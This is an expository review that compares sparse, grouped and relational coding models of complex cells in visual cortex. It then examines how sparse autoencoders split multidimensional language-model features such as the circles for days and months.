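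The 10,228 mouse neurons formed a continuous spectrum on a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. Ding and colleagues showed the images to the animals and tested 500 of the more invariant neurons. On average, these neurons responded at 75% of the level for their best image, somewhat below the prediction but well above the level for control images. The continuum is therefore not just an artefact of the network, at least for the more invariant neurons.

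Only a small subset of the neurons were invariant to phase alone. Others responded to any crop of a preferred texture. Many had what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance: one part of the receptive field, the region of the image that affects the neuron, required a fixed pattern, while another part tolerated shifts of a finer texture. Such a neuron resembles a simple cell beside a texture-tolerant cell, so neither a single filter nor a single group norm describes it. The share of phase-invariant cells may differ in monkeys and cats, which have much better visual acuity than mice.

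Monkey recordings also show a continuum, but in how sparsely individual neurons respond to natural images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports this continuum in 443 macaque neurons that its models predicted well enough. The study's simulations relate this sparseness to phase. The images that least activate a simulated simple cell share its orientation but differ in phase, whereas those that least activate a simulated complex cell form no such coherent set. Sparseness is thus related to the simple–complex distinction but does not measure it.

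If simple and complex cells are distinct classes, the two layers of ISA correspond to cell types that electrode recordings can identify. If they are the ends of a continuum, ISA has no unit for the cells in between, because each of its units is either a signed filter or a norm that ignores sign. The statistical argument for grouping would still hold, since squaring and summing are steps in a calculation and need not take place in two populations of neurons. But the division between simple and complex cells would no longer count as independent confirmation of the model.

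A continuum doesn't rule out a hierarchy. Ding and colleagues also analysed a mouse dataset that combines recorded activity with a map of the connections between neurons, and found that, within the upper layers of the cortex, neurons were more invariant than those that supplied their input. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* suggests that the first stage could lie outside the cortex, in which case pooling would begin with filters that are not simple cells. Its small networks explain 71% of the variance in neural responses, and it predicts that their first layer may resemble the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex.

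### Slowness in place of sparseness

Even if the groups resemble complex cells well enough, sparseness is the reason only if other principles fail to produce the same cells. The main alternative is slowness. Slow feature analysis (SFA) searches a chosen family of functions for those whose outputs change least over time, holding the variance of each output fixed to exclude constant functions. If the family contains all quadratic functions of the image, the solutions include units that tolerate changes of phase. Slow subspace analysis (SSA), which Kayser and colleagues introduced in 2001, instead keeps the fixed groups of ISA and makes their energies change as slowly as possible. Both methods seemed to show that slowness and sparseness lead to the same complex cells.

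Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, tested this by comparing ISA and SSA with only the objective changed. Both methods used the same whitened input and optimization method, and both summed the squared outputs of orthonormal filters in groups of two. ISA minimizes the sum of the group norms $e_k$, while SSA penalizes the change in each group's energy between successive frames, $e_k^2(t) - e_k^2(t-1)$. They used patches of 121 pixels, removed the mean, and kept all 120 remaining dimensions, so each method had to produce a complete set of 60 groups.

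They started with patches that drifted randomly over photographs by up to 2 pixels per step in each direction. SSA learned pairs of sine waves about 90 degrees out of phase, which gave the expected phase invariance. But the waves filled the whole patch, and the group energies were very close to the patch's power spectrum, which is its energy at each spatial frequency and orientation.

This follows from the mathematics of shifts. If the opposite borders of a patch are joined, a shift changes the phase of each full-patch wave but not its amplitude, so the energy of the pair stays constant. With joined borders, SSA did recover these waves and reached essentially perfect invariance. In ordinary patches, new material enters at the border, so the energy must change somewhat, but further training still improves little on the full-patch waves. When Lies and colleagues started from these waves, training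 reduced the penalty on new data by only 13% for shifts of up to 1 pixel and by 4% for shifts of up to 3.

Training on rotating patches produced filters with waves that run around the centre, and patches that grew and shrank produced filters concentrated near the border. The slow filters therefore depend on the transformations in the training sequence, whereas ISA does not use the order of frames.

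On natural films, SSA learned waves spread across the patch, much as it had for shifts, while ISA learned small localized patterns. Slowness should favour large receptive fields in other algorithms too, because a cell with a small receptive field stops responding when a moving edge leaves it. Sparseness favours selectivity, and a cell can be selective by responding in only one place.

This undercuts the claim that the two principles give similar results. Both produce phase invariance, but Lies and colleagues point out that the architecture of both methods already builds in some invariance. The results differ in localization, which the architecture does not determine. Earlier studies had looked mainly at low-frequency filters, where the difference is hard to see because a small patch has room for only a cycle or two. At high frequencies, filters learned for slowness have many stripes, which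 is rare in recorded complex cells.

Spike-triggered covariance provides a second test, this time of SFA, which does not fix the number of dimensions each unit uses. Lies and colleagues trained SFA on drifting photographs, represented in 100 dimensions, and analysed its units as if they were neurons. On average, 80 dimensions were significant per unit, compared with only a few in each of the 130 recorded cells. Measured counts are lower bounds, but a shortage of spikes is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so complex cells are less invariant than slowness alone would make them.

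Lies and colleagues combined slowness and sparseness in one objective and varied their relative weights. At an intermediate setting, the filters achieved slightly more than 80% of the possible gain on both measures at once. This percentage depends on the units of the two objectives, so it is not an exact measure of the trade-off. The filters were localized and looked much like those of ISA. A defender of combined models can therefore reply that the cortex could give up a little sparseness, gain a great deal of slowness, and still have the receptive fields that physiologists observe.

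The reply is sound, but it also means that if a mixed model's filters look like those of ISA, their shape is not evidence that slowness helped to form them. Lies and colleagues conclude that sparseness mostly determined the receptive fields in earlier combined models, and that removing it would change them drastically while removing slowness would change them little. Cadieu and Olshausen's model penalizes both many active amplitudes and changing amplitudes, so the same caution applies, and evidence for its slowness term has to come from how the amplitudes behave over time.

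### What a match can establish

Lies and colleagues see generative modelling, which tries to capture all the variation in the data, as the deeper principle behind both objectives. The natural measure of success is then the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to images it has not seen. By that measure, the case for small groups of edge filters is weaker than their appearance suggests. The ISA likelihood favoured large groups, which are a step towards a single group that contains every filter. The norm of that single group is the length of the whole whitened patch, which no rotation of the filters can change, so all orthonormal filters, striped or not, fit equally well. Much of what a subspace model gains over ICA may therefore come from shared contrast rather than from groups that resemble complex cells.

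If a model matches a cell's responses, its principle is sufficient to produce them, given the architecture and the data. The match doesn't establish that evolution or learning followed that principle, particularly when part of the match comes from a sum of squares built into the model. The cells may also serve another purpose, such as representing objects stably, as in Yun's model, even if a sparse code would produce similar cells.

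Experiments on development could separate the principles more directly. Lies and colleagues suggest comparing animals that see smooth movement with animals that see discrete jumps during the early period when experience shapes the visual cortex. If complex cells depend on slowness, jumps should impair their invariance, whereas ISA learns invariance from patches in random order. They also suggest measuring both objectives on neural responses as an animal matures, and cite one study which found that sparseness decreases over development. If the cortex were learning mainly to make its responses sparser, sparseness should increase, although it could still decrease if other demands on the code grew at the same time.

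## Do these models give up the idea that an image is a sum of features?

Plain sparse coding assumes that an image is a weighted sum of atoms and that the weights are independent. Independent subspace analysis (ISA), topographic ICA and complex-valued sparse coding drop the assumption of independence but keep the weighted sum. Bilinear models and mapping units also change the sum, by multiplying variables for what an image contains by variables for how it has moved. The sparse manifold transform uses single atoms and learns which of them are neighbours, as an alternative to grouping them.

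### Dependent coefficients in an ordinary sum

Hyvärinen and Hoyer use the ICA equation, $I = \sum_i s_i b_i$, unchanged for both ISA and topographic ICA. The extensions change only the prior on the coefficients, replacing the sum of absolute values with a sum of norms over groups or neighbourhoods. Given the same filters, all three models compute the same coefficients for every patch and differ only in the probability they assign to it. Because of this difference, training produces different filters in each model.

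The group norms do not add. Suppose one quadrature pair responds to two overlaid waves of contrast 1 whose phases differ by $\delta$. The coefficients add, but the norm of the result is $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\delta}$. This is 2 when the waves line up, 1.41 when they are 90 degrees apart, and 0 when they are 180 degrees apart and the light stripes of one cancel the dark stripes of the other. These models still describe the image as a sum of features, but a later stage that receives only the norms can't treat it as one.

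### Nonlinear coordinates inside a feature

In complex-valued sparse coding, each atom contributes a pattern $f_i$ that depends on an amplitude and a phase:

$$I = \sum_i f_i(A_i, p_i).$$

Contributions from different atoms still add. Doubling $A_i$ doubles an atom's contribution, but the phase $p_i$ enters through a cosine and a sine, so it does not act as a weight. If two images show the same wave at contrast 1, with phases of 0 and 90 degrees, their average is a wave at 45 degrees with a contrast of only 0.71. Averaging the phases instead gives the same wave with a contrast of 1. If the phases are 0 and 180 degrees, the waves cancel when the images are averaged.

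The model is nonlinear only because it writes each coefficient as an amplitude and a phase. This is useful because it describes movement separately from content, so Cadieu and Olshausen's second layer could represent a given movement with the same pattern of phase changes in any patch. If each atom has two real coefficients instead, the same model is an ordinary sum of features.

### Multiplying content by transformation

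Ordinary sparse coding needs a separate atom for each place where a feature can occur. Grimes and Rao (2005), in *Bilinear Sparse Coding for Invariant Vision*, wanted to learn a feature once and then move it. Their model has one set of coefficients for content, $c_i$, and another for the transformation, $r_j$:

$$I = \sum_i \sum_j c_i\, r_j\, b_{ij}.$$

The model is called bilinear because it is linear in either set of coefficients when the other is fixed. When the transformation is fixed, the model is ordinary sparse coding with atoms $\sum_j r_j b_{ij}$, which are the original features moved to new places. Doubling both sets of coefficients quadruples the image, so the image is not a sum of separate contributions from the two sets.

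The image is still a sum of the patterns $b_{ij}$, but the multiplication restricts their coefficients. In the main experiment, with patches of 10 by 10 pixels, 100 content coefficients and 10 transformation coefficients determine the coefficients of 1,000 patterns. The ten patterns for feature $i$ can be treated as a group with coefficient vector $c_i r$. The vectors of all active groups must therefore lie along the same line, whereas in ISA each group's vector can have its own direction. This restriction suits a patch that moves as a whole, but not one in which two edges move in opposite directions.

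Grimes and Rao propose to fix this by giving each feature its own transformation:

$$I = \sum_i c_i \sum_j r_{ij}\, b_{ij}.$$

If nothing restricts the transformation coefficients $r_{ij}$, the products $c_i r_{ij}$ can form any vector within group $i$, and the model is again a sum of groups. It differs from a sum of groups only if the coefficients must correspond to real movements. They reported preliminary results for this restricted version and expected that it could greatly reduce the number of features needed.

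The original model is trained with much more information than ISA gets. The training procedure takes a patch from a photograph and shifts it by up to 3 pixels along both axes, which gives 49 versions. The algorithm finds the content from the unshifted patch and holds it fixed while fitting the transformation for each shift. It then moves a stored code for that shift slightly towards the average over many patches. The learned features were localized and oriented, and ten numbers were enough to code all 49 shifts. To get this compression, Grimes and Rao had to drop the sparseness penalty on the transformation. A sparse code with a separate unit for every shift would bring back the copying they were trying to avoid.

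They tested invariance with a model trained on larger patches and vertical shifts. For shifts of up to 3 pixels, the content code changed by less than 2% on average, while the code of an ordinary sparse model changed sharply with small shifts. The test favors the bilinear model, though, because the model inferred the transformation using the original content code and only then estimated the content again. A system given only the shifted patch has to infer both at once.

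That is hard because each estimate depends on the other. Grimes and Rao could not get reliable convergence when they adjusted content, transformation and patterns together, so they adjusted them in turn. *Learning to Represent Spatial Transformations with Factored Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* (Memisevic and Hinton, 2010) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. It notes that Olshausen, Cadieu, Culpepper and Warland described two models in 2007, a bilinear one and a "remapping" one that avoids the problem by predicting a transformed image from an untransformed one.

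### Mapping units and shared planes of rotation

A mapping unit also avoids the problem by starting from two images. It represents the relation between them and leaves their content to the images themselves. Hinton introduced the idea in 1981. If $I_i$ is a pixel of the first image and $I'_j$ a pixel of the second, the input to mapping unit $k$ is

$$m_k = \sum_{i,j} w_{ijk}\, I_i\, I'_j.$$

Suppose each image is a single row of pixels with values 0 and 1. The product $I_i I'_{i+1}$ is 1 only if pixel $i$ is bright in the first image and its right-hand neighbour is bright in the second. A unit that adds these products counts the bright pixels that seem to have moved one step to the right, whatever pattern they form. Memisevic (2012) explains in *Learning to relate images* that a weighted sum over both images can't do this, because its value depends as much on what the images show as on how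 they match.

The model can also produce the second image from the first. With the mapping units fixed, the second image is a linear function of the first, so the model can find a movement in one pair of images and apply it to a new picture. Here the model gives up the idea that an image is a sum of features, because it treats the second image as a warped copy of the first and needs no dictionary of what either one contains.

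The model needs a weight for every combination of a pixel in the first image, a pixel in the second and a mapping unit. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels and 200 mapping units, it has 512 million weights. Memisevic and Hinton replace each weight with a sum of products, $w_{ijk} = \sum_f w^{x}_{if} w^{y}_{jf} w^{h}_{kf}$. Each factor $f$ then applies one filter to the first image and another to the second, multiplies their outputs, and passes the result to the mapping units. With 100 factors, the number of weights falls to 340,000.

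This version was trained on pictures of random dots. Its filters became waves when the dots shifted, and a polar version of these waves when the dots rotated. Random dots contain no edges to learn, so the shape of the filters must come from the movement, whereas in ICA and ISA it comes from the photographs.

Memisevic explains the waves by treating a transformation as a matrix that acts on the pixels. If the matrix preserves the length of every image vector, as a shift does when opposite borders are joined, it breaks up into rotations within separate planes. For shifts, each plane contains a sine wave and a cosine wave of one frequency. All shifts share these planes, called eigenspaces, and differ only in the angle of rotation within each plane. Transformations share their planes when they commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Two shifts commute, but a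 shift and a rotation about the centre generally do not, so a model of both needs two sets of planes.

To recognize a transformation, the model therefore has to detect the angle between two projections onto the same plane. If the projections have length 1 and angles $p$ and $p'$,

$$\cos(p' - p) = \cos p' \cos p + \sin p' \sin p,$$

which is a sum of products of filter outputs, one from each image. When an image has hardly any energy in a plane, it says little about the angle there, so a mapping unit has to pool over several planes.

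The energy model of complex cells squares filter outputs, and squaring a sum produces a product term. If $a$ is a filter's output for the first image and $b$ is the matching filter's output for the second, then $(a+b)^2 = 2ab + a^2 + b^2$. An energy model that receives two film frames, or the views from two eyes, therefore computes the product that a mapping unit needs, plus terms for how strongly each image drives the filters. Memisevic concludes that the main use of complex cells in models of vision may be to encode relations between images rather than invariance to position.

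This shows what such cells could compute, but it is not evidence that the cortex uses them that way. ISA learned similar sets of filters from unrelated photographs, so a model can find them without comparing images. However, the argument fits complex-valued sparse coding well. The phase change between two frames is the angle in question, and a model that infers the phases first can find it by subtraction. With polar coordinates, a model therefore does not need to multiply content by motion explicitly for movements that turn these planes.

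### Atoms as landmarks

All the grouped models assume that one multidimensional feature needs a group of coefficients. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) starts from ordinary sparse coding, with one coefficient per atom. It treats each atom as a landmark on a curved surface, or manifold, whose coordinates are horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. An edge usually falls between landmarks, so a few neighbouring atoms become active together, and their weighted sum approximates the missing atom between them.

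The dictionary does not record which atoms are neighbours, so the method learns this from film. A matrix $P$ assigns each atom a point in a new space, and a frame with coefficients $s_t$ gets the code $\beta_t = P s_t$. Chen and colleagues choose $P$ so that each frame lies about halfway between the frames before and after it:

$$P s_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} P s_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2} P s_{t+1}.$$

They minimize the squared error in this relation while keeping the new coordinates uncorrelated and of unit variance, which rules out the useless solution $P = 0$. The method resembles slow feature analysis, but it penalizes only departures from a straight path at constant speed, rather than all change. An edge in steady motion incurs no penalty, so its position can stay in the code.

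Four coordinates describe one edge, but a patch often contains several edges, and their codes add. Two edges at positions 2 and 6 along a line have the same total, 8, as two edges at position 4. Adding a coordinate for the square of the position distinguishes the two pairs, because its totals are 40 and 32. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with 300 landmarks on a disc. Two coordinates were enough to recover a single point. With 21, they recovered four points at once, although slightly displaced.

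They learned 4,000 atoms for film patches of 20 by 20 pixels and mapped them to 200 dimensions. The sparse coefficients changed abruptly from frame to frame, but the mapped code changed smoothly. The mapped code also kept most of the picture, since they could recover a good approximation of the film by finding sparse, nonnegative coefficients that produced the same 200 numbers. Atoms that were close in the mapped space were more alike in length and orientation than atoms that were close in pixel values.

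The image is still a sum of atoms here, since the map only reorganizes the coefficients. This is no longer true when Chen and colleagues stack several layers, because decoding an upper layer includes a sparse search at each step down. Setting two third-layer atoms to half strength produced an image with the features moved to positions in between, rather than the two atoms' images superimposed.

### One group or many landmarks

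For an edge that moves across its stripes, landmarks and groups can carry exactly the same information. Let $b^R$ and $b^I$ be a quadrature pair, and place landmark atoms at evenly spaced phases $q$, so that $b_q = \cos q\, b^R + \sin q\, b^I$. If their coefficients $s_q$ cannot be negative, the landmarks together contribute

$$\sum_q s_q b_q = \Big(\sum_q s_q \cos q\Big) b^R + \Big(\sum_q s_q \sin q\Big) b^I.$$

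The two bracketed expressions are the coefficients of the pair. A map that places each landmark at the point $(\cos q, \sin q)$ computes both coefficients, which determine the amplitude and phase, so the landmark code and the map together lose none of this information.

The costs differ. Landmarks leave some of the L1 penalty's unevenness in place, and removing it takes more atoms:

| Description of the full circle | Atoms | Extra penalty halfway between atoms |
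|---|---|---|
| Landmarks every 90° | 4 | 41% |
| Landmarks every 45° | 8 | 8% |
| Landmarks every 22.5° | 16 | 2% |
| One group | 2 | none |

The number of landmarks needed also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If 4,000 atoms are spread evenly over horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale, each coordinate gets only about eight steps. A group needs only a few patterns when mixtures of them can produce every version of the feature. However, someone has to choose the group's size, while the landmark method has to learn its map and, in this form, needs video to do so.

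Groups are inefficient when a feature takes few coordinates to describe but its versions spread over many dimensions. A group for one shape at ten separate places needs ten dimensions, and its norm still cannot distinguish one shape from two. A landmark code has one active atom for each shape, so the number of active atoms gives the number of shapes. Its L1 penalty is 41% higher for two equally strong shapes than for a single shape with the same group norm, which is appropriate because the image contains two shapes.

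The two descriptions therefore predict different data and different patterns of activity. If a feature is a group, its coefficients should fill the subspace, and every direction should be a possible version of the feature. If landmarks are the better description, the data should stay close to a thin curve or surface, and most mixtures of distant atoms should never occur as a single feature. As the edge moves, the energies of a pair's two coefficients rise and fall together over many images, whereas activity in a landmark code passes from one atom to the next. Two landmarks on opposite sides of a circle may never be active in the same image, so a method that groups atoms by shared activity would have to connect them through the atoms in between. The learned atoms alone cannot show which description is right, because a sparse penalty on single coefficients favours landmarks even where a group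 would fit the data exactly. The same ambiguity applies to a sparse autoencoder that spreads one feature over many latents, which provides landmarks without specifying how they connect.

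## What goes wrong when a multidimensional network feature is fitted with single directions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a multidimensional feature only by spreading it over several atoms, which is called splitting. This is a problem only if networks contain such features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal test of whether a shape such as a circle of months is one feature or two.

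### When two dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of a model's inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that make it either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the parts are independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a mixture if $b$ stays at zero on a share of the inputs while only $a$ varies, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

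The latitude and longitude of place names might be separable. A code that gives each breed of dog its own axis is a mixture, because a dog has only one breed. A Gaussian cloud is always separable, because a rotation can align its principal directions with the axes. The coefficients of a quadrature pair are not separable, because they form a circular, sparse cloud and stay dependent under any rotation.

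Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

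Here $v$ sets the direction of the band, $c$ its position, and $\epsilon$ (0.1 in the paper) its width. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The days of the week show why a graded score is useful. If the days were seven sharp points evenly spaced around a circle, a line through any two would contain 2/7 of the data. The strict definition would therefore class the circle as a mixture, but its mixture index would be only 29%, compared with 67% for three points at the corners of a triangle and about 22% for a continuous ring.

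### The circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the larger Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and projected the result onto its principal components. In three GPT-2 clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Out of 1,000 clusters ranked on a combination of the two indices, the one for days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. The first principal component mostly corresponded to intensity, and the circle widened as intensity increased, so the complete shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

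To test whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it also has the circles, so a model can have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers found a plane in which the days or months lay on a circle. They moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day, so the plane contains nearly everything about the day that the calculation needs.

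They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and at radii of up to 2. They concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle, as a phase encodes the position of an edge. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and Tuesday, so the circle can represent times between the seven labels.

Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features. Most such features might have more than two dimensions, the clustering might miss them, or they might be rare. The paper's definition of a multidimensional feature is also purely statistical, so it doesn't depend on how the model uses the feature.

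Later work confirms the circles and finds other shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports a circle for days, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving activations along these shapes smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found day and month rings in Mistral 7B and changed its calendar predictions by moving activations around them. Neither experiment tests whether the features are irreducible. Both also used sentence templates in which little varied except the concept of interest, which makes a clean curve more likely to appear.

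### Too few active atoms

In a published SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 with the largest contributions accounted for only 28% of the set's total activation. One possible cause of such splitting is a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius $t$, only one atom can be active at a time, and the reconstruction error can be at most $\varepsilon$. Each atom covers the points within an angle of $\arcsin(\varepsilon/t)$ on either side of its direction, and also the opposite points if its coefficient can be negative. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $t$, this angle is 5.7 degrees, and covering the circle takes 16 atoms if coefficients can have either sign, or 32 if they cannot be negative. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles these numbers. If two atoms can be active together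 and coefficients can have either sign, two atoms are enough to reproduce the whole circle exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature that spans $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ atoms active and $k < d$, the number of atoms $N$ satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. A counting argument explains the exponent. Any $k$ atoms span a slice of the feature's subspace, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of that slice make up a share of the sphere proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $N^k$ ways to choose the atoms. To cover the sphere, $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ must therefore be at least some constant, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

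The table gives the factor by which this minimum grows when the permitted error falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| Atoms active at once | $d = 2$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 | exact with 2 atoms | 3.2 | 100 |
| 3 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | 10 |
| 6 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | exact with 6 atoms |

The proof assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of directions in its subspace. A ring in a plane meets this condition, but seven sharp points do not, and seven atoms can represent them without error. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions also fails the condition. Even with one active atom, the number of atoms the curve needs grows roughly in proportion to $t/\varepsilon$ rather than $(t/\varepsilon)^5$.

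The limit $k$ applies to one feature, whereas an SAE usually limits the number of active latents for the whole input. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with noise and several features, but only when the total number of active atoms is smaller than the dimension of a single feature. SAEs for language models commonly allow 64 or more active latents, so the extended bound does not apply to a two-dimensional circle. Splitting could still occur if other features in the same text used up most of the active latents.

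Their experiment with artificial data shows both situations. Each input combined four features, with between 1 and 16 dimensions each, and the TopK SAE kept a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension: 8.1 for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for one with 16 dimensions. A basis needs two atoms per dimension when latents cannot be negative, because each axis needs one atom for its positive direction and one for its negative direction. With 32 active latents, the four-dimensional features still used 8.0 atoms, but the 16-dimensional ones used 646.8. Even with the extra atoms, the share of variance explained within the 16-dimensional features fell from 92.6% to 47.1%.

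### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra atoms

An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when every atom may be active. As with the moving edge, it costs more to represent a point between two atoms than a point on one of them. Take the point (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1, and a loss equal to half the squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of absolute coefficients. With one atom along each axis, the best coefficients are 0.507 each, which leaves an error of 0.2 on both axes. The loss is

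$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) + 0.2\,(0.507 + 0.507) \approx 0.243.$$

An additional atom along the diagonal can represent the point alone, with a coefficient of 0.8:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^2) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.18.$$

The third atom lowers the sparsity penalty for this point, but it doesn't expand what the dictionary can represent, because the two original atoms already spanned the plane.

Dalili and Mahdavi's second theorem shows that the same thing happens for every direction within the subspace that is not already in the basis. When all the basis atoms are active, the L1 penalty $\lambda$ leaves an error of size $\lambda$ on each axis. If a new atom of unit length has coordinates $c_1, \dots, c_d$, its overlap with this error, for inputs whose coordinates have matching signs, is

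$$\lambda \sum_i |c_i|.$$

The atom stays unused only if the overlap is at most $\lambda$. The absolute values of a unit vector's coordinates add up to more than 1 unless the vector lies along an axis. An atom in any other direction therefore lowers the loss on some inputs, and it doesn't raise the loss on the rest because its coefficient can be zero there. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $t/\sqrt{d}$ so that there are inputs for which all the basis atoms are active.

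Even when a dictionary consists of a basis and spare atoms that are exact copies of basis atoms, it is not a local minimum, because an arbitrarily small rotation of one copy lowers the average loss.

As with landmarks for a moving edge, the benefit of adding atoms shrinks quickly. With atoms every 22.5 degrees, even the worst-placed point on the circle has a loss of only 0.183, close to the minimum of 0.18. The theorem establishes that splitting reduces the loss, but the reduction can be too small to justify many atoms, especially if they could be used for other features.

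The result also depends on idealized data, with a single noiseless feature spread evenly over a sphere of fixed radius. It assumes the best possible coefficients for each input, whereas an SAE computes them in one step with a trained encoder. It does not apply to TopK training, which does not penalize the size of coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi state that their analysis does not show that TopK training must split features.

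### Does tiling crowd out rare features?

Even a useless extra atom would do little harm if the dictionary had atoms to spare. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied the case in which it does not. A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a feature's values trace in activation space, and tiling means covering it with atoms that each represent one part. Michaud and colleagues assume that every latent serves a single feature and that the features lie in orthogonal subspaces. The average loss is then

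$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ the number of latents devoted to it, and $L_i$ the loss that remains when it is active.

One latent is enough for a feature that is either present or absent, but additional latents can keep improving the fit to a manifold. The next latent is best used wherever it reduces the total loss most, and a tiny improvement on a very common manifold can reduce it more than the first latent for a rare feature.

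They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. When $\beta$ is small, the benefit of adding latents to tile the same feature shrinks slowly. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the total number of latents $N$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would represent only about five times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features when $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$.

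Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial manifolds. For a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ at about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, as it would for a basis.

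This seems to conflict with the L1 theorem, since extra directions would still lower the loss with ideal coefficients. The encoder probably explains the difference. A latent in these SAEs becomes active when a weighted sum of the input exceeds a threshold. With a weight vector of length 1 and a threshold of 0.9, it responds within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1. At radius 2 it responds within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never responds. Latents that tile the circle at one radius will overlap at larger radii and leave gaps at smaller ones. A TopK encoder without offsets compares latents with one another, and scaling the whole input does not change their order. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to such encoders.

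Features in language models probably vary in radius, since the circles that Engels and colleagues found widen with intensity. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument that manifolds do not crowd out rare features.

Their other evidence is less clear. They estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When the latents are ranked by frequency, their firing rates fall with exponents between 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1 + \alpha$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the model's range. Splitting would also distort the estimate, because it divides one frequent feature among several less frequent latents.

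Michaud and colleagues also looked for atoms that nearly coincide, as they would if many atoms tiled one circle. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, only 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, each of those neighbours belonged to a latent that never fired. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had many more near-coincident atoms, but some may be duplicates. This check can detect dense tiling of a circle, but thousands of atoms could cover a high-dimensional sphere without any two being that close. They leave open whether manifolds crowd out rare features in real SAEs.

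### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE could avoid splitting by using the same few atoms for every value of a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this capture, and defines it as one fixed set of atoms reconstructing every point on the feature's manifold to within a chosen error. The set can have no more atoms than the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold. Splitting can take two forms. In shattering, different regions of the manifold use nearly separate sets of atoms. In dilution, the sets overlap heavily, but no small set reconstructs the whole manifold.

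The paper proves that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold if the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle in a plane, this limit is 1/3. Adding a diagonal atom to the two axes exceeds the limit, because the diagonal has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each axis. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that have not split the feature, and it does not establish whether training will produce them. An ordinary SAE can also miss the strict standard for capture without serious splitting, because nonnegative latents need at least three atoms to surround the centre of a circle.

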